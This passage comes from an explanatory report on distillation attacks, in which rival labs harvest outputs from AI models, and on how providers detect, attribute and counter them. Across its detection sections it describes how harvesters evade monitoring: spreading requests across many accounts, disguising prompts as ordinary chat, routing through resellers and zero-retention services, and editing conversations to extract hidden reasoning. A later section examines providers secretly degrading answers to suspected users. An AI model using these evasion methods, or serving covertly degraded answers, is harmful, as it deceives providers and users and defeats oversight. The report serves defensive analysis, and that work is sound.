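| Campaign OpenAI found in July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 requests a day each, or one every 100 seconds. Nobody types that many, but a developer running several coding agents could reach that number, because an agent can send a new request each time it reads a file or runs a test. A company that uses Claude to answer customers' emails might send far more from a single account. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer requests a day than many people send in one conversation, so a limit low enough to catch those accounts would also catch a large share of Anthropic's customers.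 Some of Alibaba's accounts may have been far enough above the average for a limit to catch them.

Researchers have tried to judge accounts by the content of their queries instead of the number. PRADA, a method Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019 to protect image classifiers, measured the distance between each new picture a customer sent and the most similar picture they had sent before. An ordinary customer's distances formed roughly a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time generated many of their pictures by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve, and PRADA raised an alarm when the distortion grew too large. In the paper's tests, it caught every attack then known without a false alarm.

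That result depended on how attackers chose their pictures in 2019. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs may produce the same kind of curve as an ordinary customer. PRADA also analyzes each customer's requests separately, so a harvester who divides the requests among thousands of accounts leaves it little data on each one.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to two detectors from 2025. QUEEN tracks how sensitive an account's queries are and alters the answers once that sensitivity passes a threshold. D-ADD looks for accounts whose queries have an unusual distribution. Diao and colleagues are proposing a rival defence, so they have a reason to stress the detectors' weaknesses, but later tests on real chat logs support their objection.

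### A group of accounts

Accounts that look harmless on their own may share a payment card, an internet address or a schedule. In DeepSeek's first campaign, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that somebody was dividing one stream of work among many accounts. While investigating the use of Claude for virus research, Anthropic traced one account's logins to proxies that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

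Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A company may pay for fifty employees with one card, and all fifty may start work at nine from the same office address with the same prompt template. Investigators therefore need several signs that rarely occur together, such as a shared card, disposable email addresses and connections routed through homes in different countries. A ban can produce further evidence. Alibaba's quick move to a second pool of accounts was a good reason to think the two pools belonged together. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines another possible source of evidence, the software that divides up the requests.

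If a harvester hides all these links, the provider has only the prompts as evidence. Khilar (2026) tested how much a provider can learn from them in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*. The study used public logs of real chatbot conversations and treated each internet address as an account. Khilar added 50 harvesting accounts that together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, mostly taken from datasets for training models. Each account averaged about five prompts a day, close to Moonshot's rate.

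Khilar's detectors turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its topic. They compare each account's topics with the previous month's traffic, then look for a group of accounts whose topics differ from it in a similar way. An unusual interest in geometry is weak evidence of harvesting in one account, but it may be strong evidence if fifty accounts drift towards the same kind of geometry problem in the same week.

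Khilar designed the detectors using one set of weeks and then tested them once on 17 later weeks. Three versions caught straightforward campaigns in 86–100% of those later weeks, with false alarms just under 2% of the time. In the earlier weeks, methods that judged each account separately had caught at most 1%. When Khilar partly disguised the campaigns as ordinary conversation, the best detector caught them in 50–96% of weeks and the other two caught none.

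Evading detection also made the harvested data less useful for training. Khilar trained a small student model on the data from each campaign and measured how much its score on a maths test improved. The campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement from an undisguised campaign. This is encouraging for providers, but it rests on one very small student and one test. For a student that already had the skill and mainly needed to learn the answer format, disguised prompts worked about as well as any others.

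The main weakness of the experiment is that harvesters made up 14–50% of the accounts in each sample. When their share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. If Anthropic had a million active accounts, Alibaba's 3,500 would be 0.35% of them. A provider could raise that share by searching only accounts that already look suspicious, such as those using residential proxies. Khilar's method also worked well for finding the rest of a partly identified campaign. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96–100% of the total, though the test conditions were favourable because the campaign's size was known in advance.

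Error rates also vary a great deal with the traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether a batch of prompts differs statistically from normal ones. It reports that the test caught 100% of pure harvesting traffic, with 0.3% false positives, across fourteen pairings of harvesting and normal traffic. Khilar ran what appears to be the same test on the chat logs, where it caught 60% of campaigns built from maths problems, with 11.6% false positives.

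One reason is that ordinary users coordinate without meaning to. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than the most unusual group of innocent users that week. By one of Khilar's measures, this innocent coordination roughly doubled between two periods of the same log, so a provider can't rely on a single measurement of it.

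Customers who benchmark models are particularly hard to tell from harvesters. Khilar simulated a customer running a standard set of maths problems through ten accounts, and the three detectors flagged this activity in 87–100% of weeks, as often as they flagged harvesting. The detectors responded to accounts changing topic at the same time, which happened in both cases.

A detector can also miss harvesting if the records used to train it on normal traffic include harvesters' requests, as they will if harvesters have used the service for months. In Khilar's tests, contaminated records sharply reduced the detection rate of every method.

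Khilar also suggests testing a suspected group of accounts instead of only watching it. The provider slows the accounts at random times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work. But it took twelve weeks, and 82–98% of the time it also flagged legitimate teams whose software switches accounts automatically.

### What watching the prompts can't guarantee

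The computer scientist Ari Karchmer has proved a limit on defences that only observe queries. For models simple enough to write as a moderately sized decision tree (a flow chart of questions), no such defence that runs in a reasonable time can both let ordinary customers use the model freely and catch anyone trying to copy it. The proof relies on a widely used assumption in cryptography.

The proof works much like encryption. An attacker can choose queries that look random to any efficient observer and use a secret only the attacker knows to work out the model from the answers. The defence therefore has to let some attackers through or block customers whose queries really are random.

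Karchmer's theorem rules out guaranteed detection, but it doesn't rule out a useful detector. It also doesn't show that anyone could affordably copy a large language model this way, since such a model is far more complicated than a small decision tree. But the theorem is a good reason to doubt any provider that promises to catch all harvesting by reading prompts.

Khilar gives a simpler argument that applies to models of any size. Suppose a provider accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks, and in 10% of weeks some innocent group behaves exactly like a harvester. A detector that reads only prompts will flag the innocent group as often as it flags harvesters. It can catch harvesters at most 10% of the time, because flagging the innocent group in 10% of the weeks when it appears already produces false alarms in 1% of all weeks. In general, the highest possible detection rate is the acceptable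 false alarm rate divided by how often the innocent lookalikes appear.

If a harvester imitates ordinary use imperfectly, the provider can still detect the harvesting by collecting evidence for longer. Khilar shows that the number of weeks required is inversely proportional to a statistical measure of the difference between harvesting and normal traffic, so halving that measure roughly doubles the wait. The harvester keeps collecting outputs in the meantime.

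Requests that Moonshot relayed from its own customers are the hardest to tell from ordinary heavy use. Still, an account that carries a dozen strangers' conversations may switch between languages and subjects in a way that one person's account doesn't. Khilar did not simulate relays and calls doing so the most important remaining experiment.

Neither limit applies to evidence from outside the prompts, such as a stolen card.

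### Naming the lab

Linking accounts may identify only a reseller that serves several labs. To name a lab, a provider needs evidence of who was using the accounts. In February Anthropic said it had combined internet addresses, infrastructure and request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt). In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

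Some labs probably revealed who they were by using Claude for their own engineering. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor its training runs, and Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure. An engineer who pastes a company's code into a prompt can reveal much more about the employer than an internet address does. Such prompts may be how Anthropic learned that SenseTime had bought transcripts, because the purchase would have left no trace in Anthropic's logs.

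Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", but it has not published the underlying logs or explained what evidence that level of confidence requires. Even specialists have to guess at its methods. Khilar, for example, writes that a single fixed prompt linked Alibaba's accounts. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used such a prompt, but does not say that it linked the accounts this way.

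Outsiders also can't tell how many innocent accounts a provider linked by mistake, or how many campaigns it missed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. But a provider can measure a fall only in the harvesting it can detect, and a lab that has learned to hide looks the same in the logs as one that has stopped. An independent auditor with confidential access to the logs could check the attributions without revealing the provider's detection methods to harvesters, but couldn't check for campaigns that left no evidence.

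### Blind spots

When a harvester uses a cloud platform, the cloud company may know who is paying and where the requests come from, but the AI company knows much more about what harvesting looks like. Amazon, for example, has told customers of Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models, that those companies can't see the customers' prompts. Anthropic found that Moonshot's first campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account.

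Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to insist on one. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators can't later compare a month of prompts from different accounts.

In an investigation of virus research, Anthropic found that a platform serving scientists in countries where Claude isn't offered had sent their requests through a zero-retention service, which hid the content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days and the scientists kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. The scientists were not distilling Claude, but harvesting through the same route would be just as hard to reconstruct.

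A reseller hides harvesting among its other customers' ordinary requests, such as those for recipes or help with code. The provider can stop the harvesting without telling the two apart, because its terms forbid resale and it can close every account in the reseller's network. But it has to tell them apart to work out which lab was responsible and how much that lab took, which matters more for a lawsuit or sanctions than for a ban.

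When an app records transcripts and a lab later buys them, the requests may all have been ordinary. To detect this kind of harvesting, the provider would have to inspect the app's business, receive a tip from an employee, or find the transcripts on sale.

### Sharing evidence between providers

A reseller's accounts may look harmless to any single provider, especially if the reseller splits its traffic among several. If Anthropic told OpenAI which cards and proxies it had linked to a banned network, OpenAI could search for them among its own accounts. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and authorities. Some coordination also happens through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that sharing about distillation remained limited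 because companies weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A warning about a stolen card seems unlikely to harm competition. An agreement among providers to refuse the same customer is riskier because it resembles a boycott, particularly if the customer is a rival AI developer. According to Just Security, courts will probably allow narrow sharing of security information, but cautious company lawyers are likely to limit it because judges would weigh each arrangement on its facts. The safest approach is probably for providers to share the evidence and decide individually whom to ban.

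Companies had similar worries about sharing information on hacking. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate cybersecurity sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cybersecurity threats.

The 2015 Act covers only some harvesting, because its definition of a threat excludes conduct that solely breaks a consumer terms of service or licence agreement. A warning about stolen API keys should qualify, but one about a customer who signed up honestly and trained a rival model probably would not. Fake accounts fall somewhere in between, so a provider warning others about them would do better to describe the fraud than the distillation. The Act also doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and companies must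 remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat from their warnings.

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress has not renewed it for the long term, but DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a short-term package moved the expiry date to 11 December. The Act had already lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

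Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law's protections through 2035 as part of the defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). In early December, the law was due to expire within a week.

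Just Security calls on the Justice Department and the FTC to confirm that narrow cooperation against distillation is lawful, and on Congress to follow with a specific exemption. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. IAPS points out that the House bill on distillation does not address the antitrust and privacy problems. It would first have officials investigate the legal barriers, which seems sensible given how little the companies have said about what they want to share.

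A separate dispute makes this a bad time to ask for an exemption. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow down AI development. AI companies have also sought a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A company's lawyers are likely to be more nervous about any new arrangement with competitors while the lawsuit continues, even though neither dispute concerns lists of stolen cards.

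The House bill would create a confidential channel for providers to report attacks to the government, which could help officials build a case for sanctions. The channel would be less useful for stopping a campaign in progress unless officials passed warnings on very quickly.

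## How often are legitimate users blocked by mistake?

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 5,000 of which belong to harvesters. Its detector flags 90% of the harvesters' accounts, or 4,500. If it also flags 1% of legitimate accounts (its false-positive rate), that adds 9,950 accounts, and only 31% of all flagged accounts belong to harvesters. This percentage is low because the base rate, the share of all accounts that are harvesting, is low. Legitimate accounts outnumber harvesters' accounts by 199 to 1, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

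| Harvesting accounts | False-positive rate | Harvesters flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 82% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the flags much more reliable. But if the provider then drives away 90% of its harvesters, the share of correct flags falls back to 31%. The provider should therefore require more evidence before each ban as harvesting declines.

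Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its distillation classifiers below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The classifiers screen requests, so the figure is presumably a share of requests, not of accounts. If so, a firm that sends a million legitimate requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked. It might also have to pay for them, because on 24 September Anthropic resumed charging for certain requests blocked before Claude responds.

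An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the hypothetical provider's one million legitimate customers run tests or build datasets, and the detector flags half of them but no other legitimate customers. Its false-positive rate is only 0.5%, but it poorly distinguishes customers who run tests or build datasets from harvesters.

### Judging accounts together

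A provider can avoid many mistakes by judging linked accounts as a group. Suppose ten accounts share a payment card, and the provider acts only if its detector flags at least three of them. With a 1% false-positive rate, about one innocent group in 9,000 would get at least three flags, if the mistakes are independent. A group of ten harvesting accounts would almost always get at least three.

Mistakes about colleagues' accounts often aren't independent, because colleagues use the same software and prompt templates. A detector that misjudges one colleague may well misjudge the rest. Judging accounts as a group can therefore produce fewer mistakes, but each one affects more users. Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to a specific organisation and act against all of them together, which makes sense against a harvester but would be severe for a company it had wrongly identified.

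In April 2026 a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic restored the service and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. There is no sign that Anthropic suspected the company of distillation, but a mistaken distillation ban would stop work in the same way.

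Closing a reseller's network also affects people who did not harvest outputs. The largest network that Anthropic described in February carried unrelated customers' requests as well. Anthropic was entitled to close it, and customers who knowingly used it to get around the country restrictions have little reason to complain. Others may have used an app without knowing where its accounts came from. These users would struggle to appeal, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells users to log in with the banned account to reach the form, and that account belongs to the reseller.

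The owner of a stolen API key is in a similar position. A post on OpenAI's forum, *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, describes a company that noticed $100 of unexpected use on its API key and replaced the key immediately. A week later OpenAI banned the company for "Distillation", then banned its new account for "Recidivism". The poster wonders whether the unexpected use caused the flag. If a thief had been harvesting outputs through the key, OpenAI correctly detected the harvesting but mistakenly blamed the customer for it.

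### Who looks like a harvester

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for accounts with heavy usage for their subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. These are reasonable signs to investigate, but many honest customers show them too. An insurer might run 200,000 claim letters through one prompt template overnight. A startup with a deadline might buy a subscription and reach its usage limit on the first day.

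Safety evaluators' traffic looks even less like ordinary use. They send thousands of standard test questions and may ask a model to explain its reasoning to check whether the explanation is honest. In Khilar's simulation, a customer running maths tests through several accounts set off the detectors as often as a harvester did. 0dev's *Anthropic Clarifies API Ban Policy Regarding LLM Evaluation Harnesses* reports a real case involving software that runs such tests. An Anthropic representative blamed a user's ban on a false positive from an automated classifier, and said the company doesn't ban people for using that software with other models.

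Developers who test AI agents also produce repetitive, automated traffic. In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, Yobelock describes building a tool that rewrites marketing copy and running more than 100 automated test cases on OpenAI's own evaluation platform before the ban. *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file* describes having one copy of Claude write instructions for another and passing the second copy's errors back to the first. In *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a Google user who ran many chat sessions at once suspects that Google mistook multitasking for a bot. All three users are guessing at why they lost access.

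Academics who build datasets are harder to classify. A linguist who asks a model the same 500 questions in 60 languages has collected 30,000 answers but hasn't trained anything. If she then trains a small classifier on answers from Gemini, she has broken Google's terms, though she is hardly the kind of rival providers worry about. Whether a flag on her account is a mistake depends on whether the provider wants to enforce every clause or stop competitors from copying its models.

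Some customers have the provider's permission to distil its models. CNAS (2026), a think tank, notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to enterprise customers. These customers may send the same requests as a harvester, and a detector that checks only prompts can't distinguish between them. The provider can exempt permitted customers if its sales and security staff share records.

People who use a VPN, which routes their traffic through another location, can look as if they are hiding. *Appeal Regarding False Positive ToS Flag on Developer Account* describes a developer who needs a proxy to keep a stable connection to Google and suspects that the changing internet addresses led Google to restrict the account. Such mistakes probably affect people in countries with poor or censored networks the most.

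### Bans, appeals and reversals

Several people besides Yobelock say OpenAI wrongly banned them for distillation. Tommy (2026), in *Account Deactivated for "Distillation"*, says the account was only for academic research, learning and everyday work, and that an appeal filed on 8 July had gone unanswered for three days. Yobelock had waited more than two weeks, and says support staff claimed to have no record of the email address OpenAI had sent the ban notice to.

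These posts are weak evidence of how often mistakes happen. People whom OpenAI banned correctly have good reason to write the same thing, and those who got their accounts back quickly have little reason to post. The cases of the 60-account company and the evaluation software are better evidence because the users regained access or Anthropic admitted the mistake, but neither case is known to have involved a distillation flag.

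Anthropic publishes totals for all its bans. The table combines the latest figures, from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with its figures for the previous half-year. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
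| Overturned, as a share of appeals | about 3% | about 11% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The higher success rate on appeal could mean that Anthropic was banning more innocent people, or that its reviewers had become better at spotting mistakes.

The figures cover every kind of violation, so they are of little use for understanding distillation bans. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic says it has closed tens of thousands of accounts associated with distillation. Even if all of those closures fell between January and June, they would make up less than 1% of the bans in that period, so the totals would barely change if the number of wrongful distillation bans doubled.

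The 0.37% figure is a reversal rate, the share of bans that a provider later undoes. It is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate accounts that a provider wrongly flags. Many innocent users never appeal, so a low reversal rate can hide many wrongful bans. Suppose the hypothetical provider banned everyone its detector flagged at the 1% false-positive rate. If one in twenty of the 9,950 innocent users appealed and half of those won, the provider would reverse about 250 of its 14,450 bans, or 1.7%, even though 69% of the bans were wrong.

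Reversals can also overstate the number of wrongful bans, since a harvester may win an appeal with a convincing false story. If Anthropic's reversals were mostly correct, it wrongly banned at least about 42,000 accounts in six months, and nobody outside the company knows how many more. Anthropic could estimate the total by thoroughly investigating a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not their owners had appealed, and publishing separate results for distillation bans.

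### What each response costs

A provider that suspects an account doesn't have to ban it. Helen Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. If a provider wrongly bans a small firm that pays $200 a month, the provider loses that revenue, but the firm may lose a product that its own customers depend on. The provider therefore has less reason to avoid the mistake than the firm would like.

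Blocking a single request does the least damage. The user sees the refusal and can rephrase the question or complain, although an automated system may fail if its developer didn't plan for one. A ban is much worse. Anthropic lets people on its consumer plans log in after a ban to export their data, but this doesn't help a business whose software has stopped working. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic often closes accounts less than two hours after a distillation campaign begins, which limits what a harvester can collect but leaves little time to ask an innocent customer for an explanation.

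Slowing an account down is easier to undo. Anthropic puts stricter usage limits on accounts involved in repeated extraction attempts, and may then ban them. If an innocent firm is slowed to half speed, its overnight job finishes the following afternoon. That is annoying, but the firm will notice and can ask why. However, slowing accounts is useless against a campaign spread thinly across many of them, such as Moonshot's.

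An identity check is more severe than slowing an account but less severe than banning it. If the hypothetical provider asked all 9,950 wrongly flagged users for identification and 95% of them passed, about 500 would lose their accounts. The other 9,450 or so would keep theirs, but only after handing over a passport or driving licence.

Anthropic's *Identity verification* requires a physical government document and rules out photocopies, digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so an honest user waiting for a replacement licence could fail the check. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the document and a selfie, and the contract limits what Anthropic's fraud-prevention partners may do with the data. A user whose facial data leaks cannot change it as they would a password. In Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*,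 Anthropic says that the checks apply to a "small number of cases". ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that Anthropic has not said what share of users that means, and that privacy advocates worry about AI platforms gathering identity data from millions of people.

The check can confirm that a customer is a real person in Singapore, but not what she will do with the answers, which is what the provider wants to know. It works best against resellers with thousands of invented customers, and worst against a harvester who pays real people to sign up.

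Some defences inconvenience customers whom nobody suspects of harvesting. Since 31 August, new API accounts have been unable to edit certain earlier parts of a conversation with some Claude models, because harvesters made such edits to get at hidden reasoning. False-positive rates do not include the work of updating legitimate integrations, which Anthropic acknowledges was needed in some cases because of its new restrictions.

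### Answers made worse in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected harvesters, which works only if the user doesn't notice. The tactic is appealing because a harvester who gets a refusal tries another account, while one who gets slightly worse answers may waste money training on them.

Secretly altering a suspected harvester's answers works because the harvester doesn't know, but the secrecy also prevents an innocent user from finding out. The answers still arrive on time and read fluently. If one contains an error, the user will probably blame the ordinary unreliability of language models, and asking again from the same account may bring another altered answer. The user also has no ban to appeal. A provider that switched from bans to secret alteration could therefore report fewer bans and fewer reversals while treating just as many innocent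 users badly.

Harvesters are actually better placed to discover the alteration, because few ordinary customers have systems like theirs for detecting tampering.

The harm to a wrongly flagged user depends on what the provider changes in its answers. Altering word choice would do little harm, but altering facts or steps of reasoning could do a great deal. Suppose a clinic opens an API account and, in its first week, runs ten years of patient letters through a model to list each patient's medicines. A new account at maximum usage with one repeated prompt matches the advisory's warning signs. If the degraded answers leave a blood thinner off one list, a doctor may prescribe something that interacts dangerously with it. The clinic should check the lists, but it will have decided how thoroughly to check them based on the quality it saw in a trial, before the provider became suspicious.

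A law firm that uses a model to find termination clauses in 3,000 leases has a similar problem. It might test the model on 50 leases, find it accurate, and then stop getting accurate results halfway through the job.

When a provider mistakenly flags a researcher's account and alters the answers it receives, the errors can spread to other people's work. A safety evaluator would be testing a model that other customers don't get, and might publish a score that is too low or a wrong risk estimate. A second team with an unflagged account would fail to reproduce the result, and neither team would know why. Academics who share a dataset of altered answers would pass the errors on to everyone who used it.

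Customers may have unknowingly agreed to some of this. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policies, interprets Anthropic's API usage policy as allowing the company to block or modify outputs silently. Such a clause would help a provider answer a complaint that it had deceived paying customers, though a court might still object if the provider charged full price for answers it had deliberately made less accurate.

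The safest course would be to secretly alter answers only when there is strong evidence against an account from outside the prompts, such as a stolen card, and never to alter facts. For weaker suspicions, a visible countermeasure is better even though it warns the harvester. Anthropic's practice of passing some flagged requests to a weaker model could be a good compromise if the customer can see which model answered.

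### Remedies

More specific notices would be an easy improvement. OpenAI's notices gave "Distillation" as the reason, so users knew the accusation, but those who posted about the notices had to guess what they had done. A provider can't explain its detection methods without teaching harvesters how to avoid them, but it could say which API key and dates were involved. The company with the unexpected $100 charge could then have checked whether someone else had used its key, and a harvester would learn almost nothing from those details.

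An appeal helps only if someone answers it before the damage is done. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If each took a reviewer 15 minutes, Anthropic would need around 70 people working eight-hour shifts every day, which a company of its size could afford. ConductAtlas finds nothing in the policy that requires Anthropic to offer an appeal or give prior warning, so users may have no right to the appeals it currently allows.

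A provider could also let an established business customer keep sending requests, under a lower rate limit, until a person had reviewed the ban. A harvester posing as a business would get some extra data this way, but the provider could cap the amount. Excluding new accounts and accounts linked to stolen cards would be sensible.

Two-stage screening can catch some mistakes before they affect customers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which is about blocking harmful requests, describes a lightweight classifier that screens everything and a more accurate one that examines only what the first one flags. The first classifier can produce more false positives because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Anthropic now also uses a two-stage system against the extraction of reasoning. Suppose that, in the hypothetical example, a second check kept the flags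 on 90% of the flagged harvesters and cleared 95% of the flagged innocent accounts. Then 4,050 harvesters and about 500 innocent accounts would still be flagged, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the second check has to use different evidence, or it will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Verifying evaluators and other heavy users in advance may work better than letting them appeal after a block. A university could register a project, name the accounts and estimate how many requests it will send. The provider could then investigate only traffic that departs from the plan. It would need to check applications carefully, because harvesters have already exploited Anthropic's programmes for education and security research. Strict checks would favour large institutions over students and independent researchers.

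Verified access also has a weakness for safety research because evaluators would need permission from the company they are evaluating. A provider could refuse a critic, or quietly let the critic's access lapse after an embarrassing result. An outside body that approved researchers for several providers at once would reduce this problem.

Maldonado wants Congress to add explicit safe harbours for academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing to the House bill on distillation. She warns that the bill's public list of attackers could harm organisations that officials wrongly identify. A listed company would stand to lose far more than an API account. Her safe harbours would protect researchers from government sanctions, but they wouldn't oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to keep a researcher's account open. To protect those accounts, the providers would have to promise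 in their terms not to ban people for good-faith research, and let someone outside the company decide disputed cases.

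## Can outputs be made useless for training, or traceable?

A provider that can't keep every harvester out can try to make its answers less useful for training a student model, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Making answers less useful is difficult because customers and harvesters want much the same thing. A clear, correct solution to a maths problem helps both the person who asked for it and a student model. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, argues that distillation copies the link between questions and good answers, which is also what customers pay for.

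A defence therefore has to exploit some difference between customers and harvesters. A student model learns more from the steps that led to an answer than from the answer itself, which is often all a customer needs. Harvesters also have thousands of accounts, whereas most customers have one.

### Hiding the reasoning

Providers mostly rely on hiding the reasoning trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, but AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy. Customers can't read the encrypted copy, but they send it back with their next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning.

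According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting now returns the raw reasoning trace. A separate model writes a summary of it, and newer Claude models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. Several models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

Harvesters partly defeated earlier versions of this protection, and Anthropic tightened it during 2026. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company limits editing of earlier parts of a conversation by checking that the encrypted reasoning comes back with the same conversation that produced it. The check began with new accounts, where Anthropic sees the most distillation, but it covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

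Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a further restriction, which began with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Encrypted reasoning from that model and some later ones works only in the account that produced it or a linked account. A harvester that loses an account therefore can't reuse its saved reasoning in a new, unlinked one.

None of this should make Claude's answers less accurate, because Claude still reasons in full before it answers. But customers pay for all the reasoning, including the part they can't see, and they have less information for working out why an answer is wrong. Developers who don't want to update their software for the new check can let the API discard the old reasoning, but Claude may then use many more tokens.

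Hiding the trace also doesn't stop anyone from asking for a worked solution, as Alibaba did. A provider can't refuse all such requests without also refusing pupils who want to see how a sum is done. Anthropic says summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training, but doesn't say by how much.

### Antidistillation sampling

Output perturbation leaves the reasoning visible but alters it so that a student model trained on it learns less. One of the best-known methods is antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works.

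A language model normally picks each token at random, favouring the likelier ones. Antidistillation sampling changes the probabilities in four steps:

1. The provider chooses a small model as a stand-in for the harvester's student, and measures its loss (a score for how badly it does) on a task such as maths.
2. For each token the teacher might write next, the provider estimates how much that loss would rise if the stand-in trained on the token. Real training would be far too slow, so the provider compares the stand-in with a copy that it has nudged slightly towards worse performance. Tokens that the worse copy finds more likely are the harmful ones.
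3. The provider gives each token a score of log(p)/τ + λΔ. Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature (which sets how varied the writing is), Δ is the estimated rise in the student's loss, and λ is the strength of the defence.
4. The provider converts the scores back into probabilities and picks a token.

Suppose the teacher would write "so" with 60% probability and "then" with 40%, and the temperature is 1. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the probability of "then" rises to about 64%. If λ is zero, the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. Either word might be fine in that sentence, but over a long solution the method will sometimes choose a word that leads the teacher itself to make a mistake.

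The original test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a teacher model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student model of 3 billion. The student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by about 20%. Few customers would accept that drop in the teacher's accuracy to hinder a harvester.

### Rewriting the steps

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher model finish its solution, then had a second model rewrite the steps without changing a correct final answer. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, they had a language model propose instructions, trained small student models on the rewritten solutions, and had the language model use the results to propose better instructions.

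The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher, students with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder, competition-level MATH. Rewriting cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and left it below 20% on both sets. Rewording the collected solutions before training made the damage worse, as did a training method that gives more weight to the most informative steps.

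The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, with about 120 billion parameters, was far larger than the teacher and corrected its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same gain. It would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

Any harm to users is harder to judge, because the main experiments measure only whether the final answer is right. Ma and colleagues required the rewritten steps to stay coherent, but steps that teach a model to reason badly might also mislead a person who reads them to learn the method or check the result.

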